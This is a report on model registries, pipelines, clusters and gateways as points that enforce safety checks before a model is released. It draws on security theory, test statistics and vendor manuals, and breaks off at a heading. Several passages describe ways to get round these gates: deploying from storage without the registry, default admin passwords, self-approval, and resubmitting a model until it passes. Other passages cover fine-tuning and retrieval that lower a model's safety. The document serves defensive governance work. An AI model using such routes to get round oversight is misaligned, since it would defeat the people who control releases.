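# MLOps platforms and model registries as enforcement points for safety requirements

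## How a trained model reaches users, and where it can be stopped

MLOps (machine-learning operations) is the practice of building, releasing and running machine-learning models through repeatable, mostly automated steps. An MLOps platform is the software a company uses to train, test, store, release and monitor its models. A central part of most platforms is the model registry, a catalogue that lists the versions of each model with their files, test results and approval status. Some large companies build these tools themselves. Many others rent them from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Microsoft, or use MLflow, an open-source platform that the software company Databricks started.

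Since companies release models through this software, it is an obvious place to enforce a safety requirement, such as testing every credit model for discrimination before it goes live. Security engineers call such a place a policy enforcement point, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, glossary entry *PEP*) defines as the component that carries out an access decision when somebody requests a protected resource. A separate component, the policy decision point, makes the decision. Companies often decide whether to release a model in one system, using tests and human review, and start the model from another.

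### From saved files to a running endpoint

A bank that wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions about loans and credit cards might start with a language model whose weights (the numbers that training produces) can be downloaded. Its data scientists then train the model further on the bank's own material. Each training run leaves behind files containing the new weights, the code that prepares the model's input, and a list of the software the model needs. These files are kept in ordinary cloud storage, next to the files from many unsuccessful runs.

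When a training run looks good enough to keep, a data scientist, or a script at the end of the run, enters it in the registry. It becomes a model version, which is a fixed set of files with a name and number, such as version 7 of the credit chatbot. Under the rules in MLflow's *Shared Model Registry*, version 7 never changes, and any correction becomes version 8. The entry also includes facts about the model, and MLflow's *AI Model Registry Management Checklist for MLOps Engineers* has twelve required fields for them, including an owner, a fingerprint of the training data, the test scores, a risk tier and a planned retirement date.

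Registration can start a pipeline, an automated sequence of steps that builds, tests and releases software or a model. For the chatbot, the pipeline would load the model, check the format of its answers, compare its scores with the current version's and measure how often it invents facts. MLflow suggests thresholds such as no score more than 2% below the current version's and no more than 5% disparity between protected groups. A deployment gate is a step that must succeed before the new version is released.

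The next step is approval. In SageMaker, AWS's MLOps platform, a model version can be approved, rejected, or waiting for a manual decision. A person can change this status from a menu, and a program can change it with one command, so a company may let a test score set it without human review. AWS's *Update the Approval Status of a Model* also explains that, if a company uses AWS's project templates, changing the status to "approved" starts the release, and changing an approved version to "rejected" deploys the latest version that is still approved.

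Customers use a model through an endpoint, the running service that answers their requests. According to AWS's *CreateModel*, starting an endpoint takes three requests to the cloud service. The first names the model and points to its files and to a container image, a package of the software that runs it. The second describes the endpoint's configuration, and the third creates the endpoint. The caller needs an access permission, a rule that sets which person or program may take which action, and must also provide a role that lets the service fetch the files.

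Before a customer's question reaches the model, the bank's application usually adds a system prompt, which is a standing instruction on how to answer, and perhaps some paragraphs from the bank's documents on loan conditions. The combined request may then go through an AI gateway, a service that the company uses to route all requests to its models and apply limits to each one.

### Four places to stop it

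The registry is the earliest point where a model can be stopped. It can reject an entry with missing fields and withhold approved status until the right people have signed. It has only records of who trained the model, on what data, and with what scores, and it has no record of a model that nobody registered. MLflow lists such unregistered models among the common failures, under the name "shadow AI", and partly blames registries themselves. It warns that when a registry starts out with more than fifty required fields, engineers find a way around it within weeks. This is a vendor's experience and comes without data, but it points to a real drawback of asking for more evidence.

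Unlike a registry form, a pipeline can run the model on test questions before any customer uses it. It can run only the tests that somebody wrote, and only on releases that go through it. A release that an engineer starts directly in the cloud service never triggers the tests. Practitioners nonetheless recommend pipelines more often than human approval or registries. *Architecturally Significant MLOps Guidelines for ML Model Integration and Deployment* (Amou Najafabadi, Haug and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 103 practitioner web sources, of which 53 advised automated pipelines, six advised a human approval before production and four advised a registry for reproducibility and governance. The counts measure what people write about, and much of the writing is about speed and consistency. Still, a company that followed the most common advice would have a well-automated release process, quite possibly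 without a person approving releases.

The cloud service or computing cluster that starts endpoints comes further along. It is the best placed of the four to block a release, because any model that runs there must start there, whatever route it took. Microsoft acknowledges that ordinary access permissions control who may use a workspace but do little to keep particular models out. To block models, it offers a form of policy-as-code, in which requirements are written as rules that a program can check and mark as pass or fail. One ready-made Microsoft rule compares a model's publisher and identifier with a list and can block any model not on it. Because the rule checks only names, whether a listed model ever passed a test depends on how the bank maintains the list.

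On a cluster, the equivalent is admission control, a check the cluster makes before it runs anything. In Kubernetes, widely used open-source software for running programs across many machines, admission control applies to requests that create, change or delete something, but not to requests that only read. An optional check sends the names of the container images, with any notes the user has attached for the purpose, to an outside service that approves or rejects the request. Kubernetes does not verify the notes. An image's name also does not determine which model will run. If the chatbot's weights are in separate storage and the container fetches them when it starts, the check covers the serving software but not the model. A company can write its own admission rules to check more than this, provided the information is in the request.

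The gateway works on live traffic. With Databricks' *AI governance with Unity Gateway*, a company can judge each request and response by its content and by who is calling, cap use and spending, and keep a log. The gateway is the only one of the four places that gives access to what customers ask. But it acts on a model that is already running, has no test record of its own, and has no effect on requests sent straight to the endpoint. For one AI gateway, Microsoft also lists content filters as unsupported on endpoints that serve a customer's own models, such as the bank's credit chatbot. Where filters do apply, they check the model's final answer but not its exchanges with any function it calls, such as one that looks up an account.

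### Record and control

A registry entry records whether a model version is approved, but it blocks deployment only if the system that starts endpoints checks that status and refuses unapproved versions.

In SageMaker, rejecting a model version in the registry does not by itself prevent its files from being deployed. According to AWS's *CreateModelPackage*, a version in the registry must have the status "approved" before anyone can deploy it. But the request that creates a model for hosting, described in AWS's *ContainerDefinition*, has one optional field for a registry version and another for a storage address. If a bank's reviewers reject version 7, nobody can deploy it as a registry version, but its files are still in storage, and SageMaker accepts files from storage without requiring a registry entry. Whether an employee could deploy them that way depends on access permissions and cloud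 rules, which the bank has to set up separately.

MLflow makes the same distinction in its own advice: approvals that a registry merely stores leave an audit trail but do not prevent an unauthorised release. It separates hard gates, where the pipeline cannot continue without approval, from soft gates, which log a warning and let the model through. Microsoft's rule for listed models can be either kind, depending on one setting. The deployment fails if the effect is set to "Deny", but with "Audit" it goes ahead and the breach appears on a compliance dashboard, typically within a day. The record is still useful, since after a bad loan decision the bank will want to know which version was live and who released it.

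Model registries lean towards record-keeping because of how they began. *ModelHub* (2016) proposed an early system for storing, comparing and sharing versions of neural networks, so that others could reuse and reproduce them. *EdnaML* (2022) describes another system, ModelDB, as a store of trained models that made them easier to query. *Introducing the MLflow Model Registry* (Mewald, Zaharia and Simeone, 2019) identified handover as a main problem, since the people who train a model in a large organisation are often not the people who deploy it. MLflow's registry had approvals from the start, and control over who could grant them, but these were modelled on code review between engineers. Databricks (2020) promoted the enterprise edition as a central place to collaborate and manage releases. As late as 2024, *Amazon SageMaker Model Registry now supports defining machine learning model lifecycle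 stages* described AWS's registry as a "purpose-built metadata store", while citing governance as a reason for adding the stages. Legal compliance was a later addition, and MLflow's checklist now presents its required fields as matching the documentation duties in the European Union's AI Act.

### Changes that leave the model files untouched

Even if the bank closes every route except the registry, so that only version 7 can run, the chatbot's behaviour can still change because the files are only part of what produces an answer.

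An adapter is a small set of extra weights that the serving software can load beside the original model. The usual method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves a large weight matrix *W* unchanged and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product is added to give *W + BA*. A bank might keep one adapter for mortgages and another for credit cards on the same base model. *CSULoRA* (2026) points out that even these small updates can substantially change when a model refuses. In *SafeAnchor* (2026), Llama-2-7B-Chat's safety score fell from 91.4 to about 25 after standard LoRA training on medicine, law, code, finance and science in turn. Whether training will raise or lower a score is hard to predict. *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that finance training lowered one small model's score on a test of truthfulness from 0.53 to 0.48 and raised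 another's from 0.43 to 0.46. These models are old or very small, and the figures may not carry over to newer ones, but a bank that tested only the base model would not know whether its own adapter had raised or lowered its scores.

Retrieval changes a model's input but not its weights. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested eleven models on 5,592 harmful questions, with and without paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia. For Llama-3-8B, retrieval raised the share of unsafe answers from 0.3% to 9.2%. Dangerous documents explain little of this increase. About 95% of the retrieved sets contained no harmful answer, and with those sets alone the rate was still 7.9%. In one case the model turned an article about police GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of unsafe answers barely changed with retrieval.

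A later experiment, *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026), narrows the finding by controlling which documents five open models received. All five did worst when a document contained the harmful answer. When the documents covered the same topic but lacked the answer, three models were about as safe as normal or safer, while Qwen-2.5-7B got worse. Random harmless documents gave the safest results, so added length alone does not seem to be the cause. Anyone who edits the bank's document collection is therefore changing its chatbot, and a pipeline that tests version 7 without those documents is not testing the system the bank deploys.

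Prompts and settings are even easier to change. They are often stored in the application's code. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida et al., 2024) examined 1,262 prompt changes across 243 open-source projects and found that developers had mentioned only 21.9% of them in commit messages. Filter settings can be stored in the gateway, where an administrator can loosen a filter and change what customers receive without changing the registry entry.

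Careful testing can miss the harm done by a change to the product around a model. In spring 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced complaints about the company's coding tool to three such changes. One lowered the default amount of reasoning, another introduced a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning, and the third added a system prompt instruction that, among other limits, capped most final answers at 100 words. Anthropic had tested that instruction for several weeks and found no decline. After users complained, a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop on one evaluation for two models, and the company withdrew the instruction four days after releasing it. The changes harmed coding quality, not safety, but a safety failure could reach users the same way. Anthropic now runs a broad suite of tests on every change to the tool's system prompt,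 which amounts to a deployment gate for prompt changes.

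## What theory says a binding check requires

Anthropic now runs a test suite on every change to its coding tool's system prompt. This follows a principle that security researchers wrote down more than fifty years ago. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances, including some it did not fully trust, to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out an expert panel's proposal for a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of permitted uses. The monitor must run every time, be tamper-proof, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. The same conditions apply to a deployment gate, which controls the release of models rather than access to files.

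### Anderson's conditions at a deployment gate

According to Anderson, if a system suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamper-proof and open to full analysis. At the bank, this would apply to an emergency release script, a cloud administrator's account, and anything else that can start an endpoint without the gate. A check in the service that starts endpoints comes closest to running every time, but it does not run again when somebody later edits the system prompt. Prompts, adapters and filter settings therefore need their own check.

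Anyone who can edit the thresholds, test questions or approval status that a release gate reads can change its outcome without altering its code. If the person who trained a model can also edit the file containing the pass mark, the gate is not tamper-proof, however well the vendor has protected its software.

Anderson's example of a system that failed the size requirement was a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but mostly lifted that limit while the operating system was working on the user's behalf. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor did not solve the problem, because its 200,000–300,000 instructions were too many to verify, and several attack teams had already broken in.

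A company can avoid the size problem by splitting the gate into two parts. The first compares a file's fingerprint with a signed list of approved fingerprints, which takes a short program that an auditor can read line by line. The second runs the tests that decide which fingerprints go on the list. These tests may involve thousands of prompts and a second language model as grader, and nobody can verify them completely. *Tether* (2026) makes a similar split for AI agents that type commands into a terminal. The rules in its policy engine are covered by proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. A separate component works out what a command would do, and it can still be wrong because the proofs don't cover it.

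Anderson saw little chance of making a system secure by retrofit. This is discouraging for registries that began as catalogues for sharing models. But the panel was concerned with a hostile programmer who had an account on the machine, and it described existing controls as built to contain accidents and errors. A gate with known gaps can still catch an engineer who forgot a test. The panel also thought that even a flawed machine could run a secure query service if users could access only that service and could not write their own programs. The bank could do the equivalent by withdrawing engineers' permission to start endpoints directly, so that they can deploy only through the pipeline. The check would then depend on the people who maintain the pipeline and the platform under it, a risk that Anderson also pointed out for the query service.

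### Who may approve

A reference monitor enforces a list of permissions that somebody else writes. In April 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney presented a paper on how those permissions should be set. They argued that security research had served the military's need for secrecy and neglected businesses' need to keep their records correct. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, from a meeting on the paper that October, summarises their proposal as separation of duties, well-formed transactions and an audit trail. A well-formed transaction changes a protected record only through a procedure certified to leave the records consistent, much as double-entry bookkeeping does. Under Clark and Wilson's rules, the person who certifies a procedure may not run it.

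In a model registry, the protected record is the approval status. Only a certified pipeline could set it to "approved", after the tests and a reviewer's decision, and whoever certified the pipeline could not use it to release models. An engineer could still train one version and approve a colleague's, as long as the software records who made each version and rejects that person's approval of it. The software also has to trace program accounts back to people. Otherwise, an engineer could start a script that approves the engineer's own model, and the log would show two names for one person's decision. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a monitor for AI agents that can do some of this tracing, because its rules can refer to the approvals and messages that led to the action under review.

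It is less clear that a company needs the whole scheme. Nash and Poland, of the British firm Gamma Secure Systems, examined a widely used commercial product for protecting financial transactions and found that it enforced a sensible policy, including separation of duties, yet failed both Clark and Wilson's rules and the US government's security criteria of the time. A regulator that used the rules as a checklist might therefore reject controls that work.

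### Rules that a monitor can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that a monitor that watches a program step by step and stops it before a violation can enforce only what computer scientists call safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens. Every run that breaks such a rule has some step *i* such that the first *i* steps, followed by any continuation, also break it. The monitor can then stop the program before step *i*.

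A monitor can enforce a rule such as "never call this tool." Suppose a bank's chatbot may look up balances but must never call the tool that transfers money. The first transfer call breaks the rule, and nothing the chatbot does afterwards can undo that, so the monitor can decide from the current request alone. In Schneider's example, a program may not send a message after it has read a file, so the monitor must store whether a read has happened and refuse every send once it has. "No endpoint may start for a version without approval" has the same form, so a deployment gate is at least the right kind of mechanism to enforce it.

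Schneider warned that a rule of the right form must also cover every way a program can send a message, including those "buried deep within the bowels of the target". A chatbot that can run code, for example, might reach the transfer system without calling the tool by name. The monitor must also be able to control whatever it is supposed to stop. Because it cannot stop time from passing, it cannot enforce "retest every model within 90 days", but it can enforce "no model answers requests more than 90 days after its last test" by shutting the endpoint.

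Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, extended this analysis to AI agents, using the example of an assistant that handles email and payments. A gate can exactly enforce a daily cap on transfers to each recipient, or a ban on sending anything after the user revokes access. A ban on emailing personal information to unapproved recipients also has an enforceable form, but a person or program has to judge whether a text contains personal information. If a fallible classifier does this, the guarantee becomes statistical, and sometimes the gate can meet it only by blocking everything. Many requirements for a chatbot, such as not giving dangerous advice, also depend on such judgments.

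The rule "be fair on average" has a different problem, which is that no finite run of decisions can break it beyond repair. Suppose the bank wants its credit model to approve two groups of applicants at the same rate over the long run. One group may be well ahead after 1,000 decisions, but later decisions could still even out the rates. *Algorithmic Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2025) showed that, without assumptions about what drives the decisions, no monitor can reliably estimate the long-run average either, because a string of refusals might go on forever or turn into approvals at any moment.

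"On average" could also mean across everything the model might do, in which case the rule applies to all possible runs taken together. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, give the example of a limit on mean response time over all runs of a system. Nobody can check this limit on one run, because the acceptable delay in that run depends on the delays in all the others. Similarly, one refused loan doesn't show whether a model is fair.

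A bank could instead use a rule that a monitor can enforce. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) describes a website that shows advertisements from two companies with equal bids, where each company's running share must stay between 40% and 60% after an initial period. If one company has had 40 of the first 100 slots and the next is about to go to its rival, a simple monitor overrides that decision. The paper's method overrides decisions at random, more often the further the share has drifted, and keeps the share within the band with high probability. Swapping advertisements does little harm, but in lending the same method would give or refuse someone a loan because of decisions about earlier applicants.

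A deployment gate would normally check a measurement, such as the gap between groups in a bank model's approval rates on a test set, and it can enforce a limit on that measurement exactly. Whether the model is fair to the bank's real customers depends on how well the test set represents them.

### Losses along the chain

Even with an enforceable rule, the gate stops only the unsafe versions that reach it, fail the test and stay blocked. Suppose 90 of 100 unsafe versions reach the gate and the other 10 bypass it. If the test catches 80% of the 90, or 72, and managers override 10% of those blocks, about 65 versions stay blocked. In general, the share of unsafe versions stopped is *c* × *d* × (1 − *o*), where *c* is the share that reach the gate, *d* is the share of those that the test catches, and *o* is the share of blocks that managers override.

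| Invented case | Reach the gate | Fail the test | Stay blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90 | 72 | about 65 |
| Side route closed | 100 | 80 | 72 |
| No overrides | 90 | 72 | 72 |
| Test catches 95% | 90 | 85.5 | about 77 |
| Test catches everything | 90 | 90 | 81 |

The better test helps most here because the test was the weakest part. But even a perfect test would stop only 81 of the 100 if the side route and the overrides remained.

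The table also assumes that a company can improve one link without affecting the others, which is doubtful. Ray uses a standard statistical result to show that, for a given body of evidence, there is a best possible trade-off between missing violations and blocking harmless actions. If the bank reaches 95% just by tightening the pass mark, it will normally also block more safe versions. Managers who see many false alarms may override more blocks, and with these numbers the whole gain disappears once they override about 24% of the blocks on unsafe versions. Ray also shows that when blocking changes what an agent tries next, scores collected without the gate may not predict how the gated system will perform. The proof concerns software agents, but engineers can also respond to a block, for example by looking for the side route.

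### What a clean test run rules out

Suppose the bank's release test has 300 prompts, drawn independently from the kinds of question customers ask, and version 7 answers all of them safely. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so with 95% confidence the bank can rule out only failure rates above about 1%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) gave surgeons a shortcut for this calculation, the rule of three, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. After *n* operations without a given complication, its true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of requests to get the expected number of failures. With a 1% failure rate and 10,000 requests a day, a chatbot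 that passed every test prompt could still fail about 100 times a day.

The 1% is an upper bound, and the real rate may be far lower. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* argues that the rule of three is too pessimistic to serve as an estimate of risk. The bank would need about 30,000 clean answers to lower the upper bound from 100 failures a day to one. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calculates that measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000, with a standard error of a tenth of that rate, takes about ten million runs.

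These limits apply only to prompts like the ones in the test. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) reports no failures in 604 cases and puts the failure rate below about 0.5%, but only for the mix of prompts and models in its experiment. The mix matters because failures cluster around particular inputs. When Kim and colleagues gave a small OpenAI model many variants of one arithmetic problem, about 82% of its failures involved the fraction 2/7. A test set without that fraction would have made the model look much more reliable than it was. Attackers make the calculation even less reliable because they choose prompts to cause failures.

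Testing each prompt only once can also mislead. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) repeatedly gave a small Gemma model the same prompts. The estimated failure rate was near zero with few repeats and stabilized only after a moderate number. The model failed about 5.5% of the time even at temperature zero, the setting that should make its answers most predictable.

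Rare failures can be measured with less work than counting them directly. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, compare a model before and after safety training, reverse and exaggerate the difference until failures become common, and then calculate back to the original failure rate. In 37 of 41 cases, their estimate came within a factor of three of a direct count. The method needs both models' full probabilities for each next piece of text, which a bank has if it adapted a downloadable model. A factor of three is a wide margin for a pass mark, but such an estimate is more informative than a count of zero. Reichherzer and colleagues write that "zero is not a rate" and point out that even OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra includes a result of 0.0%.

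### When the threshold becomes the target

When release depends on a score, people work to improve the score, a problem known as Goodhart's law that applies to any gate with a pass mark. A team can, without cheating, improve a model's answers to familiar test questions but not its safety elsewhere. It can also get a model through by trying repeatedly. A model with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 1 in 20 chance of getting through 300 prompts without a failure. If a team submits ten such versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. A problem similar to overfamiliarity with test questions appears in mathematics tests. Kim and colleagues cite GSM-Symbolic, a collection of new variants of well-known school problems, on which the near-perfect scores of leading models fell.

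The usual solution is to hide the questions from the people who train the model and change them regularly. This removes the advantage of having seen the test, but a limited set of questions can still miss rare failures. Suppose a team has tuned version 7 until it passes all 300 known prompts, but it still fails on 1% of other questions. A fresh set of 300 would expose at least one failure about 95% of the time. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, or ten failures a day at the bank, that would drop to about 26%.

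Hidden tests also become less effective with use, because every result that goes back to the team reveals a little about the questions. A replacement set may be harder or easier than the last, so a threshold defined relative to the current version's score, like MLflow's, works with rotating tests only if the bank runs both versions on the new questions.

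## What product documentation shows about approvals and defaults

Even a good test with a sensible pass mark stops nothing unless the platform acts on the result. Vendors' manuals are the best source on what a platform does with an approval, who can give one, and what happens if a company never configures approvals. The answers differ a good deal among MLflow, SageMaker, Databricks' commercial platform (which builds on MLflow), DataRobot (a platform for building and running models) and GitHub (where many companies keep their code and run their pipelines). Manuals describe what customers can switch on but not how many of them do, so a bank with strict controls could be using any of the five.

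### MLflow's optional login

The open-source version of MLflow does not require a login by default. According to MLflow's *Authentication with Username and Password*, whoever runs the server can require one by installing an extra component and starting the server with it. Restarting the server without that component turns the login off again. This default is reasonable on a data scientist's own laptop. But if a whole bank shares the server, anyone who can reach it over the network could change the record of the credit chatbot's version 7, and the registry could not record a verified name for the change.

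Turning on MLflow's login creates an administrator account whose username and password are in the public manual. The manual recommends changing the password as soon as possible. Security researchers have classed the shared password as a vulnerability, and OSV's *CVE-2026-2635* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, rates its severity at 7.3 out of 10. An attacker who can reach a server that still has the original password can log in as administrator and run code with that account's privileges. The entry dates from February 2026 and lists only MLflow 3.4.0 as affected, but the current manual still includes a default password. MLflow's web page also doesn't limit login attempts, so a weak replacement password is not much safer.

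An MLflow administrator has unrestricted access to every model and can change anyone's permissions. An intruder with an administrator account could therefore leak models. If the bank's pipeline releases whatever the registry marks as ready for production, the intruder could also mark a rejected version as ready and get it released without touching the pipeline or its tests.

Ordinary MLflow users start with read access to every model, unless whoever runs the server changes this in a configuration file. Read access includes the download address of each version's files, even for rejected versions. Edit access lets a user add versions and change a version's stage, tags or alias (a label that an application can use to find the version it should load). Any engineer who can add versions to a model can therefore also mark them as ready. Any user can create a new model entry and automatically becomes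 its manager. A bank that wants separation of duties could give edit access only to a pipeline's account and have engineers submit new versions through the pipeline, but MLflow does not require this.

### Approval in SageMaker

SageMaker's registry is stricter because it requires "approved" status before deployment. However, AWS's *create_model_package* documentation lists that status as an optional field in the request that registers a version. Unless the bank has a rule against it, the person who registers version 7 can approve it in the same request. Users can also change a rejected version to approved, and with AWS's project templates this starts a release just as a first approval would.

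An administrator has to write an access rule to stop engineers from approving their own models. AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon SageMaker* includes a condition for this purpose. A bank could use it to let data scientists register model versions as pending approval and let only reviewers set the status to "approved". The administrator can write similar rules for lifecycle stages, which track a version's progress from development to production. SageMaker also keeps a history of approvals and stage changes, according to AWS's *Staging Construct for your Model Lifecycle*.

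AWS's *Set up Staging Construct Examples* gives sample rules for three roles. A data scientist can submit a version for quality assurance. A quality assurance specialist can approve or reject it at that stage, then request approval for production. A lead engineer decides on that request. This is separation of duties much as Clark and Wilson described it, but the samples need correcting before use. The quality assurance stage is called "QA" in the text but "Staging" in the rules, and several rules lack commas that the format requires.

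The samples also restrict only the lifecycle stages, which SageMaker stores separately from the approval status. A version can be "approved" in three fields: its approval status, the status of its current stage, and the status of its model card, a document that describes the model. AWS makes only the approval status a general condition for deployment from the registry. An administrator can add a rule that people may use a version for hosting only if its current stage is, for example, "Production". An auditor who finds "approved" in a SageMaker entry needs to check which field it is in.

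### Deploying from storage in SageMaker

AWS's instructions explain how to deploy stored files without using the registry. *Create a model* covers serverless endpoints, for which AWS manages the computers, and lets users specify either a registry version or the location of the files. The web console steps use only stored files, because AWS supports the registry for these endpoints only through Python code. A new employee who follows those steps would therefore bypass the registry without meaning to avoid a check. In 2024 AWS promoted lifecycle stages as a way to ensure that "only approved models reach production environments", but this is true only for customers who have blocked deployment directly from storage.

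The bank can't directly require that models come only from approved registry entries, because AWS has no such condition for the request that creates a model. The conditions for that request cover matters such as network settings and tags, but none covers where the files came from, so the bank has to close the route indirectly.

The simplest way is to let only the release pipeline create models in production. The bank can also control the role that SageMaker uses to fetch a model's files. A request to create a model usually names this role, and the requester needs a separate AWS permission to pass it to SageMaker. If only the pipeline can pass the production role, and that role can read only a folder of approved files, SageMaker cannot use it to fetch rejected ones. The bank could also limit endpoint configurations to a list of named models. A model's identifier contains its name but no fingerprint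 of its files, so the bank would then have to control who can delete a model and create another with the same name.

There are other ways to get a model running. Someone with the right permission can switch an existing endpoint to a different configuration, or add a model to a running endpoint as an "inference component". According to AWS's *InferenceComponentContainerSpecification*, the request to add a component can point directly to stored files. A batch job can run a model over a file of inputs with no endpoint at all, so limits on endpoints would not cover a bank that scores loan applications overnight. To meet Anderson's condition that a check must run every time, the bank has to find each of these requests in AWS's long list of permissions and restrict them all, which is a good reason to give production permissions only to the pipeline.

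AWS's *Permissions*, part of a guide to building a secure machine-learning platform for a large company, includes a sample rule that lets someone working in a SageMaker notebook create a model and deploy an endpoint. *SageMakerStudioProjectRoleMachineLearningPolicy*, also from AWS, lets one role update both registry entries and endpoints within a single project. This is convenient for a team that is experimenting, but a bank that used the same role in production would need to check whether one person could both approve and release a model.

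### A Databricks release, step by step

Databricks offers a release process called a deployment job on its commercial platform. The simple example in its *MLflow 3 deployment jobs* has separate tasks for evaluation, approval and deployment. Each task is a notebook, a document containing code, which the customer writes or adapts from a template. The feature is in public preview, and Databricks still labels the approval step experimental.

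Suppose the bank has connected such a job to its credit chatbot. When a data scientist registers version 7, the job starts automatically. The evaluation task tests the version, and the scores appear on the version's page. The approval task checks for a tag with the value "Approved" and fails because nobody has added one, so the job stops before the deployment task. Databricks expects this first failure and advises customers to turn off automatic retries so that the job doesn't keep repeating it. After a reviewer looks at the scores and clicks "Approve", the platform adds the tag and resumes the job. The approval task now passes, and the deployment task puts version 7 on an endpoint.

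The job is fail-closed, since a missing approval blocks the release. However, the task checks only the tag, so it also passes if somebody sets the tag by hand without looking at the scores. In the simple example, a poor score doesn't block the release by itself, because the reviewer decides whether the scores are good enough. If the bank wants a fixed pass mark, it has to write one into the code.

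To approve a version, a user needs permission to tag the model and permission to manage the job's runs. Automatic starts only work if the model's owner has the job permission, so the owner may well be able to approve a version alone. A company can prevent this with a policy on who may set a particular tag. It can also require several approvals, for example with one tag that only the legal team can set and another that only the security team can set, and the job then waits for both. These policies name the people and groups who may approve, but they do not check whether the approver trained the version. A member of the security team who trained a version could therefore still give that team's approval for it.

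Anyone who manages or owns the model can disconnect the job by clearing one setting, so that new versions no longer start it. The job is therefore a weak control over a team that manages its own model. The bank could let only a central group manage the model, but engineers would then have to ask that group for anything that only a manager can do.

The job also starts with the model owner's credentials, and Databricks warns that anyone who can register a version can have their own code run as part of the job. Databricks recommends using a separate account with minimal permissions. That account still needs deployment rights for the job's last task, so code that arrives with an untested version could run with those rights before anyone has approved the version. The tag controls only the job, and Databricks does not describe any check of the tag by the endpoint itself, so the bank has to restrict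 direct deployment separately, as in SageMaker.

In Databricks' older registry, model versions moved through stages such as "Staging" and "Production". According to Databricks' *Migrate workflows and models to Unity Catalog*, a request to move a version to another stage required human approval. There were separate permissions for managing staging and production versions. In the newer registry, Unity Catalog, tags and deployment jobs replace the stages and approval requests, but creating a deployment job is an optional last step of the migration. A bank that migrated its models and skipped that step would lose the approval requirement it had before.

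The change also affects who can approve. Under Databricks' conversion table, people who could previously edit a model get permission to create versions and apply tags. They would then hold one of the two permissions needed to approve a release, so the bank would need a tag policy, or tight control over the job, to limit approval to the people who had it before. Unity Catalog also has no equivalent place for the record of past activity on each version. Databricks suggests copying anything worth keeping into the version's description, but that is a free-text field and therefore poor evidence of who approved what.

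The newer system can do more than the older registry if a company sets it up fully. A deployment job can run tests, wait for several teams to approve, and release a version to 1% of traffic, then 10%, then all of it, with a log of each run. However, the older registry's approval step did not require anyone to create a job.

### Approval rules in DataRobot and GitHub

DataRobot has no approval step unless a customer creates one. DataRobot's *Governance* notes that many organisations, especially in highly regulated industries, need more control. DataRobot's *Deployment approval policies* describes how an administrator can choose which events need a review, such as creating a deployment, replacing the model in an existing one, or deleting monitoring data. Model replacement is important for the bank because a rule that covered only new deployments would not apply when version 8 replaced version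 7.

A policy can also depend on how important the deployment is. This is a weakness because the person who deploys a model chooses its importance level, from low to critical, based on factors such as the number of predictions and the possible financial loss. If the bank requires review only for "high" and "critical" models, an engineer who rates the credit chatbot as "moderate" avoids the review, perhaps in good faith. The administrator can prevent this by applying the policy to every level, but then trivial deployments need review too. Having somebody outside the team check the ratings would take less work. A separate policy can require review when anyone changes a rating, but that would not correct a rating that was wrong from the start.

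If the administrator names no reviewers, DataRobot assigns the review to the organisation's MLOps administrators. The policy can act automatically when nobody responds. In the manual's example, it cancels a model replacement after seven days without a review, so the old model stays in use. Administrators can pause or delete a policy, and deleting it applies the automatic action to every deployment still waiting for review. DataRobot logs the events that trigger a policy. A release that doesn't trigger a policy leaves no approval record, so an auditor would have to compare the log with the full list of deployments to find unreviewed releases.

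On GitHub, a company can set rules for each "environment", a named destination such as production. According to GitHub's *Deployments and environments*, an environment can have up to six required reviewers, who can be people or teams, but only one needs to approve. A bank that lists its legal, security and risk teams might expect all three to sign, but GitHub would let the release continue after the first approval. Reviewers need only read access to the code, so a compliance officer can approve a release without being able to change the code.

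A separate, optional setting stops people from approving deployments they started. It does not check who trained the model, so the engineer who trained version 7 could approve it if a colleague started the deployment. Another setting allows deployments only from protected branches (lines of code with rules on who may change them), but if a project has no protected branches, every branch can deploy.

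By default, a GitHub project's administrators can bypass all of these rules and force a deployment, but a company can forbid this for each environment. On the Free, Pro and Team plans, required reviewers are available only for public projects. A large bank would probably have the more expensive Enterprise plan, but a small company adapting a medical model in a private project might not.

GitHub's strongest control is over passwords and keys. Each environment can store its own, and if the environment requires approval, a pipeline cannot read them until a reviewer has approved the run. If the bank kept its production deployment key only in such an environment, a pipeline that left out the review could not deploy, so a release in SageMaker would require approval in GitHub. This works only if engineers have no deployment rights of their own, and an administrator can still bypass the approval.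 GitHub also warns that pipelines running on a company's own machines are not isolated from one another, so the keys need the same care there as any other company secret.

### Who can change the rules

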